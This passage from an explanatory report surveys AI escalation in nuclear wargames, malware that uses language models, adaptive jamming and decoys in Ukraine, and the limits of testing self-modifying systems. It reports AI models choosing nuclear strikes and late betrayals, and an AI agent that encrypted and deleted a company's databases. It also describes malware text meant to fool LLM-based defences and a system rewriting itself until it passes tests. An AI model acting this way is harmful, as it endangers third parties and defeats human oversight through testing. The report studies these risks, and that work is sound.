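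The models' behavior may also reflect the texts they were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat. They praise the game's design but argue that it provides evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

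### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Payne had already found differences between companies' models in a simpler setting. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the open-source games. Language models competed against ten well-known strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

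A tournament had five phases. After each one, successful strategies gained copies and weak ones lost them. The new number of copies, before rounding and adjustment to keep the population constant, was

current copies × (strategy's average score ÷ average score of all strategies)².

A strategy that scored 20% above average would therefore grow by 44%. Selection made strategies more or less common but did not rewrite them. The language models kept the same weights and received only the moves of the current match.

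Each match could end after any round, with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament, which affects whether cooperation is the better strategy. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first betrayal and always defects after that. If the match continues after each round with probability d, constant cooperation scores an average total of 3/(1 − d), while defecting from the start scores 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well when d is 1/2 or more, so it is the better strategy when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

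On a known last turn, d is zero. A player that has cooperated until then gains by defecting, even if it never planned to deceive anyone. GPT-5.2's late attacks in the crisis games are consistent with this incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma, no player could be sure that a round was the last unless the match reached its 30-round limit.

OpenAI's models cooperated consistently, which hurt their results in hostile populations. Google's exploited opponents that kept cooperating, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a betrayal. The cooperation of OpenAI's models resembles GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended crises, but Claude's forgiving play looks quite unlike its later aggression. The tournaments used older and smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the comparison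 is weak evidence about whether a company's models behave consistently across versions. The players also could not announce moves, so the tournaments cannot show whether the models' signals matched their actions.

### Tests later in 2026

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states in 151 written scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

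These figures differ from the 95% of crisis games with nuclear strikes partly because each game contains many decisions. The 21 games averaged about 31 actions each, counting both sides. If every action had an independent 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80% of games that long would include at least one. According to the critic on LessWrong, even the most aggressive model made such strikes or went further in at most 11% of its actions. That is still well above 2%, and the difference could reflect the escalating history, the accidents or the rules for winning.

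Jensen and colleagues also asked each model each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 47% for GPT-5.2. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Replaying each crisis game several times would therefore show how much of a model's apparent strategy is random variation.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in another wargame, about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They concluded that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

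In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) looked at a single decision in the final round of a simulated crisis. The first nine rounds are fixed, the opponent cannot retaliate, and a nuclear launch guarantees victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version, although it had never deliberately chosen an all-out attack in the crisis games. So its apparent refusal to escalate fully depended on the situation.

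Newer models were sensitive to wording as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning comfortably. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Payne's simulation also requires a written analysis before every decision, which reveals the models' reasoning but may make them more aggressive.

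## Malware that asks a language model what to do next

Malware changed its appearance long before language models existed. Antivirus programs traditionally recognised a malicious file by its signature, a sequence of bytes that every copy contained. Around 1990, a virus called 1260 defeated this method by encrypting most of its code with a new key for each infection and varying the short routine that decrypted it. Copies of such polymorphic malware look different on disk but all run the same instructions once decrypted.

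Metamorphic malware alters the working instructions too. It swaps instructions for equivalent ones, changes their order or adds steps that do nothing. The new copy looks different throughout but keeps the same policy, meaning that it does the same things in the same circumstances. It has therefore not rewritten its tactics, and defenders can catch it by watching its behaviour.

### A new disguise every hour

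PROMPTFLUX uses a language model for this old task. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and it runs a fake installer to hide what it is doing. It can also prompt Google's model Gemini for new versions of its code that antivirus programs are less likely to recognise. Google's analysts found it in June 2025, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists it as experimental.

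Google's summary table lists rewriting its own source code as PROMPTFLUX's main capability, but the detailed analysis reports no successful rewrite. In one version, the malware's author had disabled the self-update function, so the program could log Gemini's replies but not replace itself with them. Another version included a prompt for Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour, keeping the fake installer and the prompt for the next rewrite. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or a network, and disabled the assets behind the project.

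Even a working version would have changed only its disguise, unless Gemini altered the program's behaviour by mistake, most likely by breaking it. Google describes no test for selecting among the new copies, like the battles between programs in Core War. Antivirus software might have acted as a crude test by deleting the copies it recognised, but the survivors would have been better disguised without being any better at making decisions.

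### Commands written during the attack

Unlike PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL reached real targets. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation.

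The program posed as an image generator. While it guided the user through making a picture, it asked Qwen2.5-Coder, a publicly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for Windows commands that would gather information about the computer and copy documents. The program ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google did not say how many people the program affected or what it stole.

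APT28 had fixed the requests in advance, so the model wrote commands for the same tasks each time. Their wording could vary between runs, which makes the malware harder to find by searching for known commands. But nothing the malware found on a computer affected its next request. It adapted less than the jammer in the opening section's example, which keeps updating its estimate of the radar.

The security company ESET identified PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, in February 2026. According to The Next Web, it sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe, which the malware carries out. Each new screen can lead to a different action, although the rule for choosing the action stays the same.

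### From a failed login to a fix

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) attributes the operation to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by running code, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The agent broke into a server used for building AI applications, then attacked a second server that held a company's databases.

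On the second server, the agent created an administrator account and tried to log in, but the login failed. Twelve seconds later, it was testing two possible explanations at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it ran new code that deleted the faulty account and created another by a different method. The new login worked 11 seconds later. The widely quoted 31 seconds is therefore the time the agent took to produce the fix, and it needed 42 seconds from the failed login to get in.

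The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

Clark cites both the speed and the code as evidence that an agent did this. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people seldom write for commands they will use once. It also adapted its code to specific failures. When a server returned data in an unexpected format, for example, the next piece of code could read that format.

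This is good evidence that a language model wrote the code, but it is weaker evidence of what a person did. Clark could not see the agent's instructions, and Sysdig could not find out where the agent got the login details for the database server, which a person may have supplied. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel argues in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, that a human still directed the model. Walton also thinks this person looked unskilled, because they kept no decryption key and gave no Bitcoin address for the ransom.

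The ransom note contained an address that Bitcoin's documentation uses as an example. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. Clark cannot tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or the operator chose it.

The answer affects whether the note was deceptive. A ransom demand implies that payment will bring the data back, which was false here. If the attacker controlled the wallet, the attacker stood to gain from the victim's false belief. If the model had repeated a familiar address, the money would have gone to a stranger, and the note would look more like a mistake than a deception.

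The agent re-planned after its failures, but nothing in Clark's evidence shows that the way it made decisions changed. It wrote a great deal of new code, which is easy to confuse with rewriting itself. In Core War, the program is the player, so a new program can mean a new policy. JadePuffer's programs were instead actions chosen by a model, which presumably stayed the same while its record of events grew, as in Payne's crisis games.

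Planted text can also mislead an attacker of this kind. In sessions weeks apart, the agent read text planted on its target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Clark treats this as further evidence that a language model was in control. This behavior also suggests that defenders could use written bait against such agents, alongside the fake servers they already use.

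### A vote among four models

CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, gives its models much less freedom. Malware of this kind usually takes its orders from a command-and-control server, a computer that the attacker runs. CLOSEDQUORUM instead asks up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to vote on its next action, according to *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's security research group Talos.

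The models vote on a fixed menu of actions, which Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) describes. The malware can steal data, hide malicious code inside another program or keep itself installed on the machine. The menu also includes "move", but the copy that Talos analysed had no code to carry it out. The option with the most votes wins, and DeepSeek's choice breaks ties. If no model gives a usable answer, the program waits and tries again.

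This tie-break gives DeepSeek much more influence than the other three models. When all four models answer, DeepSeek's choice is overruled only if none of the others picks the same option and at least two of them agree on a different one. If every model picked at random from the three working options, DeepSeek's choice would win about 70% of the time. A defender who could predict DeepSeek's answers could usually predict the malware's next move.

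Talos has not confirmed any victims. The public copy had placeholders instead of keys for the four models, so Fetterman worked out the voting process from the code and never saw the whole system run. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, Talos believes the developer meant to offer the implant to other criminals as a service, adding each customer's keys to a new copy. The companies that provide the models can close those customers' accounts, and the models may refuse the implant's requests.

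Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with a detection tool called CAIRN. It searches information about files for traces of AI use, such as embedded prompts and the addresses of model providers, and its users do not have to download or run the malware. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, CAIRN sorts the results into three tiers. The lowest is for files that merely include AI-related text, the middle for files whose AI component seems to work, and the highest for confirmed malware families.

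Weeks later, in late October 2026, Cisco Talos reported that it had seen a similar tool in live use, a command-and-control framework with built-in AI called NIK C2. Its *Threat Spotlight* also describes VOLTA, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and then uses language models to rank each victim's most valuable assets.

### Attacks built from security updates

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The main evidence was a system called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to find the flaw that the update fixed.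 It then writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and runs it without human approval.

A software company has to publish its security updates, and each update gives attackers a clue to the weakness it fixes. The update protects users who install it, but attackers can use the clue to target those who haven't.

It is less certain how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring a network after a break-in and for removing other attackers' back doors. A comment in a configuration file called the system a pilot. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that the system's exploits had led to the thefts. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, describing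 a process automated all the way to unauthorised access to organisations. A record linking one of the exploits to a particular break-in would show that the system had achieved such access.

The harm is clearer in a campaign against the print-management software PaperCut. It began in August 2026, four days after two flaws in the software became public, and hit hundreds of organisations. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the attacker probably used AI to write and test the exploits and to list targets. After getting in, the attacker took control of an entire network within minutes.

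Other attackers have adapted free tools that developers made for security testing. The FBI issued an alert in November about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and other organisations. Another is called CAIRN, like Talos's detection tool, but is a separate program. According to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), it runs agents through a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and attackers have used it against targets that include the US aerospace sector.

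### Which of these systems rewrites its tactics?

Security companies describe many of these systems as changing their behaviour or tactics during an attack. What actually changes differs a great deal.

| System | What changes | When | Evidence of real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | The form of its code, if the update function worked | Every hour in one version | None |
| PROMPTSTEAL | The wording of its commands | While it runs | Used in operations against Ukraine |
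| JadePuffer | Its plan | Within seconds of a failure | A destroyed production database |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Its choice from a fixed menu | At each vote | None confirmed |
| exploit_agent | The exploit it writes | After a software update | Stolen data, but no proven link to its exploits |

A person set up each of the five systems, but investigators found no one approving the individual changes, so approval was nominal at most by the earlier definition. The published evidence also does not show that any of the systems changed the rule by which it makes decisions. JadePuffer comes closest to what most people would call changing tactics, because it dropped methods that failed and found others that worked. It would have rewritten its tactics if it had revised its own standing instructions in response to those failures and then followed the new ones in later attacks.

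Attackers already have the parts for this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The attacker combined a coding chatbot with playbooks for scanning and theft, written in advance, and the agents handled errors on their own. An agent that edited those playbooks after each failure would be doing what the bidders in *Evolving Deception* did when they rewrote their instructions between sessions.

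The companies that supply the models can also change what malware does. PROMPTFLUX always calls the latest release of a Gemini model, so a new release could change the code it receives without any action by the attacker. After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google used what it had learned to train Gemini to refuse such requests. If malware lets a commercial model choose its actions, a similar update would give it a new policy that neither the attacker nor the malware wrote.

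Most of the deception in these cases came from people, and investigators have not described a case in which the model itself devised a deception. PROMPTFLUX's developer wrote the fake installer, and APT28 disguised PROMPTSTEAL as an image generator. Suspected North Korean attackers named their access tokens after Microsoft Copilot to blend in. Some malware also tries to deceive the defender's AI. FRUITSHELL, which Google Threat Intelligence Group saw in real operations in 2025, contains text meant to get it past security systems that use language models. Talos traced one trick of this type to a security instructor and found it in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use in an attack.

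### Fast and easy to notice

Experienced defenders would recognise many of these attacks. Clark writes that none of JadePuffer's individual techniques was new or sophisticated, and one of the flaws it exploited was from 2021. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says that most attackers still go after known flaws that organisations have not fixed, but do so faster and on a larger scale.

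They are also easier to detect. Google's November report finds that the attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code. CLOSEDQUORUM would stand out because it contacts several AI providers, reads stored passwords and hides code inside other programs, a combination that is rare in ordinary programs. Talos advises defenders to look for that combination, since they cannot simply block AI services that legitimate programs also use.

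The companies that publish these findings sell security products and have a reason to emphasise what is new, but their assessments have shifted quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's incident-response unit Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Eight months later, it was warning about attacks that ran without a human.

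After two security fixes for the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work, many probably written by AI. Security researchers had to spend time checking each one. The broken exploits had much the same effect as decoys, although there is no evidence that anyone posted them for that purpose.

Google expects the attacks to become stealthier as the models and frameworks improve, but attackers also need a reason to hide. An attacker who can finish in minutes loses little by being noticed if the defender takes hours to respond. Hultquist wants defenders to use AI agents of their own. If these cut response times to seconds, noisy attacks will fail more often and attackers will have more reason to hide. The agents in the credential-theft campaign already switched their internet addresses without an operator, which makes their traffic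 harder to block.

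## Adaptive jamming, decoys and drones in military use

Electronic warfare, the contest to use radio waves and deny them to an enemy, is the clearest military case of machines adapting to each other. Military radios and radars have long escaped interference by switching frequencies.

A radar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. The delay gives the distance to the target, and a shift in frequency gives its speed. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* distinguishes two ways to interfere with a radar. Noise jamming floods the receiver until it can no longer pick out the echo. Deception jamming records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies. If a copy arrives 10 microseconds after the real echo, the radar shows a second aircraft 1.5 kilometres further away.

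A noise jammer that knows the radar's frequency can put all its power there. If the radar can switch among ten frequencies, the jammer has to either spread its power across them, leaving a tenth for each, or guess which one the radar will use. A guess will be right one time in ten if the radar chooses at random, but if its choices follow a pattern, the jammer can learn to predict them.

### Four steps of an adaptive jammer

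DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, set out four steps for a jammer in its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme. The jammer isolates an unknown radar's signal, works out what threat the radar poses, produces and transmits a countermeasure, and judges from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure worked.

The first step is hard because so many devices transmit at once. Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues (2026) write in *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, a white paper from the manufacturer Thales, that a receiver may have to handle tens of millions of radar pulses a second. It misses some of them, catches only part of each pattern and may mix up pulses from different radars.

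Jammers usually handle the second and third steps by comparing the signal with a library of known threats and using the response that engineers stored for the match. This works against older radars with a few fixed signals. But operators can change a modern radar's signals through software, and the jammer may then find no match or choose the wrong response.

A learning jammer instead estimates how well each possible response would work against the new signal. Haigh (2026) illustrates this in *Cognitive RF Systems* with nine countermeasures in several environments. The jammer has measured only a few of the combinations, and its model estimates the rest from what the jammer can observe. The jammer can then try the most promising response, measure the result and correct the model.

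In the fourth step, the jammer cannot see the radar's screen, so it has to compare the radar's next actions with those expected of a jammed radar. An opponent could exploit this by making the radar behave as though it had lost its target. The jammer could then learn to keep using a response that doesn't work, much as defenders in the security games learned false preferences from attackers.

The loop often has to run faster than a person could follow. India's defence research organisation is developing a jammer with a range of 20 kilometres against radios that change frequency up to 2,000 times a second, according to The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios*. At that rate, a radio stays on each frequency for half a millisecond. If the jammer is 20 kilometres away, the radio's signal and the jammer's reply take more than a quarter of that time to travel there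 and back. The jammer therefore has to choose its response automatically, though it could do so by a fixed rule.

### Learning during a mission

A jammer can repeat all four steps without changing its policy. Karen Haigh, an engineer who helped pioneer the field, uses "cognitive" for systems that also learn from their own actions after deployment. In an interview reported in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), she said she wants a jammer to detect when something has failed and do something else next time.

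Jammers have difficulty learning in flight because they may see very few examples. Haigh warns that a rarely used radar mode may kill a crew before anyone has observed it several times, and that deep neural networks cannot learn from a single example while in use. One solution is to train the network before the mission, freeze most of its weights and retrain only the last layer in flight. If that layer affects which response the jammer chooses, the jammer is rewriting its own tactics.

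Courtat and colleagues also propose retraining a small part of a model, "potentially even during the mission". They want operators to check any new type of signal the system finds and, if possible, label it before it joins the training data. The software would still change its own weights, but a person would have approved the examples used to retrain it.

Radars can adapt too. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes a method in which the radar sends rapid pulses to find the direction of any jammers, then reshapes its beam to send little energy towards them, leaving them a weaker signal to copy.

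When both sides adapt, training against a fixed opponent is poor preparation. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the simulated jammer ignores what the radio does, the radio learns only which choice gives the best immediate reward, and the resulting policy fails against a jammer that responds. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the jammer's behaviour is known in advance, and develops a radar strategy that does not need this information. Both papers describe research methods, not equipment in service.

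### Who changes the jammer today

DARPA began work on cognitive electronic warfare in 2010, according to Defense News' *Pentagon looks to adaptive EW systems to thwart future adversaries* (2016). Its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme dealt with radars, while a sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), dealt with radio communications. DARPA's *BLADE* describes the aim as moving countermeasure development from the laboratory to the field, with software that would detect a new radio threat, create a response and assess the damage. After flight tests, the contractor Lockheed Martin (2016) reported that the system had countered new threats in "minutes, not months". DARPA now lists BLADE as complete.

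Despite its success, ordinary combat aircraft did not carry such a system. Colonel Larry Fenner commanded the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which reprograms the US Air Force's electronic warfare equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI* quoted him on cognitive electronic warfare in November 2024: "I just don't see that we're there yet." No aircraft carried a component that could do all the work of the engineers behind the front lines. Fenner thought AI could sooner be used to pick out unusual signals, so that those engineers would know where to start.

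During the Cold War, engineers could take weeks or months to bring a signal back to a laboratory, find a response and send it to the field. They now need to do this within days or even hours, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), which reported that Fenner's wing had halved the time in some cases. Fenner's predecessor told Breaking Defense (2023) that F-15s and B-52s had received updates every three months, and set a goal of three hours. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study by Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), concluded that the Air Force needs to respond to the most advanced threats within seconds to minutes, so even three hours would be too slow against them.

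Tests of a jamming pod called Angry Kitten show how quickly people can update jamming techniques. The pod began as a training device that imitated enemy jammers. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*, programmers in a two-week test in 2022 rewrote the pod's jamming files overnight based on that day's performance, and the next flights confirmed the improvements. In later tests on an HC-130J rescue aircraft, engineers on board changed the pod's techniques during the mission.

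Trevithick (2026), in *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates*, describes a further step in which the crew received new techniques by satellite between flights, replacing a process that had taken several days. In these tests, the pod's tactics changed within a day or even within a flight, but people wrote the changes.

Trevithick also reports that the pod made its combat debut on F-16s over Iran in 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* infers only possible combat use, based on an official photograph of an F-16 taking off. In earlier F-16 tests, the pod used files prepared before the flight. Trevithick calls a system that adapts by itself mid-mission the field's "holy grail", which implies that Angry Kitten does not do this.

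### Decoys and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more public evidence about deception with machines than about machines that change their own tactics. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) opens with an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recorded voices, suggesting that soldiers were there. Dozens of unmanned ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere, clearing mines and firing machine guns with drones overhead. They took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line.

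The loudspeakers deceived without adapting. The same may be true of the dozens of decoy drones that Russia sends almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences. A decoy drone only has to mislead the defenders briefly, because firing at it uses up an interceptor and hesitating may let an armed drone through.

Both sides also gain from changes that the other has not planned for. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable and need no radio link, so radio jamming does not affect them. Ukraine received American ATACMS missiles in 2023, and Ryan and Singer write that the missiles hit concentrations of Russian forces that did not know they were within reach. In hypergame theory terms, Ukraine had a move that was missing from the Russian commanders' picture of the game.

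According to the study's conclusion, which New America published separately online, the learning cycle for drone technology and operations was a couple of weeks in 2025, while tactics on the ground changed every two to three months. These are estimates for the war as a whole, and individual units may have adapted faster or slower.

People seem to make most of these changes. Volunteer programmers in direct contact with front-line troops built several of Ukraine's battlefield information systems, including early versions of tools that the army later adopted. Ukraine has made progress with drones that navigate without GPS. Such a drone can respond to jamming by itself, but it can do this by relying on other sensors without changing its policy.

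The examples differ in how far they have come and in who makes the change.

| Example | Stage | Who or what makes the change | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone operations in Ukraine | In combat | Mostly people | About two weeks per learning cycle |
| US jammers with threat libraries | In service | Engineers in the rear | Days or hours when urgent |
| Angry Kitten with engineers on board | Test | Engineers | During the flight |
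| BLADE | Test in 2016 | Software | Minutes |
| Retraining the last layer of a network | Proposal | Software | During the mission |

No public evidence shows a fielded weapon rewriting its own rules in combat. One could still exist, because armed forces keep much of this work secret. Fenner, for example, would not tell Breaking Defense how strong an effect a new waveform must have before the wing takes it further. A jamming technique also loses value once the enemy knows about it, so armed forces have little reason to publish successful ones. The best evidence that no such weapon was in use is Fenner's admission that aircraft lacked the necessary equipment, but it dates from 2024 and concerns only the US Air Force.

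### Whether AI helps the hider or the seeker

Geist and Blumenthal thought that AI would help the side trying to mislead. Ryan and Singer describe this view as speculation and explain the reasoning behind it. An army that wants to hide has complete data about its own forces, which it can use to model how they look to a sensor and to design false signals that look the same. The searching army has to build its tracking software from data that are "noisy, incomplete, and possibly mendacious".

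Geist later applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). Some strategists fear that AI could combine enough data to locate an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines, making a disarming first strike possible. Geist argues that the enemy could also use AI to keep them hidden. The hider has an easier task than in most battles, because the attacker has to find almost everything. If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding each of 20 launchers, independently of the others, it would have only a 36% chance of finding them all.

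The opposing argument is that having more kinds of sensors makes deception harder. Every vehicle gives off heat, noise and radio signals, so a decoy that looks right to a camera may still be too cold or too quiet. Ryan and Singer cite a maxim named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, taken from a CIA research project, that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information. Some of these channels are civilian, such as the free NASA wildfire-tracking data that analysts use to follow artillery fire in Ukraine. The head of AI at Ukraine's defence ministry expects the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data and interprets them better, according to *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026).

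Suppose 10 armed drones approach with 40 decoys, and the defender has 20 interceptors that never miss. If the defender cannot tell the armed drones from the decoys, it stops four armed drones on average. If radar identifies half of the decoys, 30 possible targets remain and the average rises to between six and seven. If a heat sensor then identifies half of the remaining decoys, 20 possible targets remain and the defender can stop all 10 armed drones.

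But this assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. If every decoy that fools the radar also carries a heater that fools the heat sensor, the second sensor adds nothing. According to the second part of Jones's maxim, a deceiver who controls more of the channels is, within limits, more likely to be believed. Adding sensors therefore exposes cheap decoys but can make an expensive decoy more convincing if the decoy fools all of them.

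Ukraine's failed counteroffensive of 2023 supports the case for sensors less than it seems to. The Russians knew where the main attack would come and placed their forces to meet it. Ryan and Singer treat this as a lesson about how hard it has become to concentrate troops unseen, but a report they quote blames leaks of secret documents, public statements by Ukraine and its partners, and Russian access to Ukrainian communications. Better camouflage would not have solved any of these problems, and none of them required AI.

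Ukraine's 2024 attack on Russia's Kursk region suggests the opposite. Ukraine could not hide the troops it gathered in the neighbouring Sumy region, so it presented them as a defence against a Russian attack. It had also encouraged the belief that it was too weak for a large offensive. Sensors could locate the troops but could not reveal their purpose. Similarly, in Hendricks and McAfee's model of feints, better surveillance could help the attacker as long as it could not distinguish the real attack from the diversion.

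Ryan and Singer conclude from such surprises that talk of a "transparent" battlefield is overstated. They also write that forces massing for an attack will almost certainly be detected. Both claims can be true if commanders can see most of what is happening but still misunderstand it.

Neither operation shows whether AI favours the hider. Leaks and poor secrecy gave away the 2023 plans. People planned the Kursk deception, and its success depended on what Russian commanders believed. If software interprets more of the sensor data, deceivers will have to mislead the software too. Haigh recalled in the JED interview that researchers in 2017 fooled a stop-sign recognition program by putting sticky notes on the signs. She blamed a narrow set of training examples and recommended more varied data. An army at war can collect such data from the decoys it shoots down or captures, which would gradually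 reduce the hider's advantage. The hider would then need to introduce new decoy designs faster than the seeker could retrain its software.

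## What can be known in advance about a system that changes its tactics

Both sides in a conflict want to predict an adaptive machine. For example, a jammer's operator wants to be sure it will never block friendly radios, while the enemy wants to know which frequency it will jam next.

A system can be predictable enough to satisfy its operator without helping the enemy. In each round of the two-target game, the defender guards target 1 with 75% probability, and the attacker gains nothing by learning this rule. The defender's commander can expect it to guard target 1 between 723 and 777 times in 1,000 rounds, with 95% confidence, but nobody can know which target it will guard next.

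A system that rewrites its own tactics can be more predictable to an attacker than to its operator. If a network defense system retrains every night on the day's attacks, its operator doesn't know what the new version will do until someone tests it, but an attacker who knows the training procedure may be able to predict its behavior before then.

The operator's main advantage over an enemy is having the system itself. Engineers can freeze a copy, test it a thousand times in the same situation and read its code, whereas an enemy usually has to wait for the system to act.

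### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

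Suppose the system rewrote its rules after trial 2,900. Only the last 100 trials tested the current version, and on their own they show no more than that its failure rate is below 3%. If a system rewrites itself every 100 trials, trials of the current version alone can never establish a limit below 3%, however long the total record. For very small numbers of trials, 3/n overstates the limit, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

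| Clean trials of the current version | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Engineers can use the older trials only if they have some reason to think that the versions are alike. If a rewrite can change only the radio frequency, earlier tests of the steering still apply. Engineers could also test the process that writes the versions. If they tested 3,000 randomly chosen versions once each and saw no failures, they could claim that the average failure rate across versions is below 0.1%. But one version in a thousand might still fail every time, and the versions written on a test range may differ from those written in response to a real enemy.

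Another option is to rerun all the old tests on each new version. This works best when the tests are quick and the system has no chance to adjust to them. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials. If the system writes ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. A system that installs the first version to pass will therefore almost certainly install a bad one, and that version's clean record will be very weak evidence that it is reliable.

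The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) guards against a similar problem by requiring test data that developers never see. A program that keeps rewriting itself until it passes would gradually make such data useless for testing, even if it received only "pass" or "fail" as a result.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. An enemy will look for situations in which the system fails, and the trials may not have included them.

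### Proof instead of trials

A proof could cover every situation, including the ones an enemy would choose. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far engineers can automate such proofs. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

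No checker can always determine whether a program will ever transmit on an emergency frequency. For any calculation, a programmer could write a program that runs it with the transmitter off and then transmits on that frequency. This program transmits exactly when the calculation finishes, so a checker that always worked could be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every calculation.

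If a system may write any code, no checker can approve every safe version and reject every unsafe one. But a checker can be useful if it sometimes returns "unknown". The system would then discard the unknown versions, including some safe ones. Engineers can also prove properties of a particular program, or restrict the programs that the system may write.

One such restriction is to limit how long a program can run. Core War battles end after a set number of steps, and two warriors can start at fewer than 8,000 different distances from each other. Anyone can therefore run every case and find out for certain how one warrior fares against another. There are far too many possible opponents to do this for all of them.

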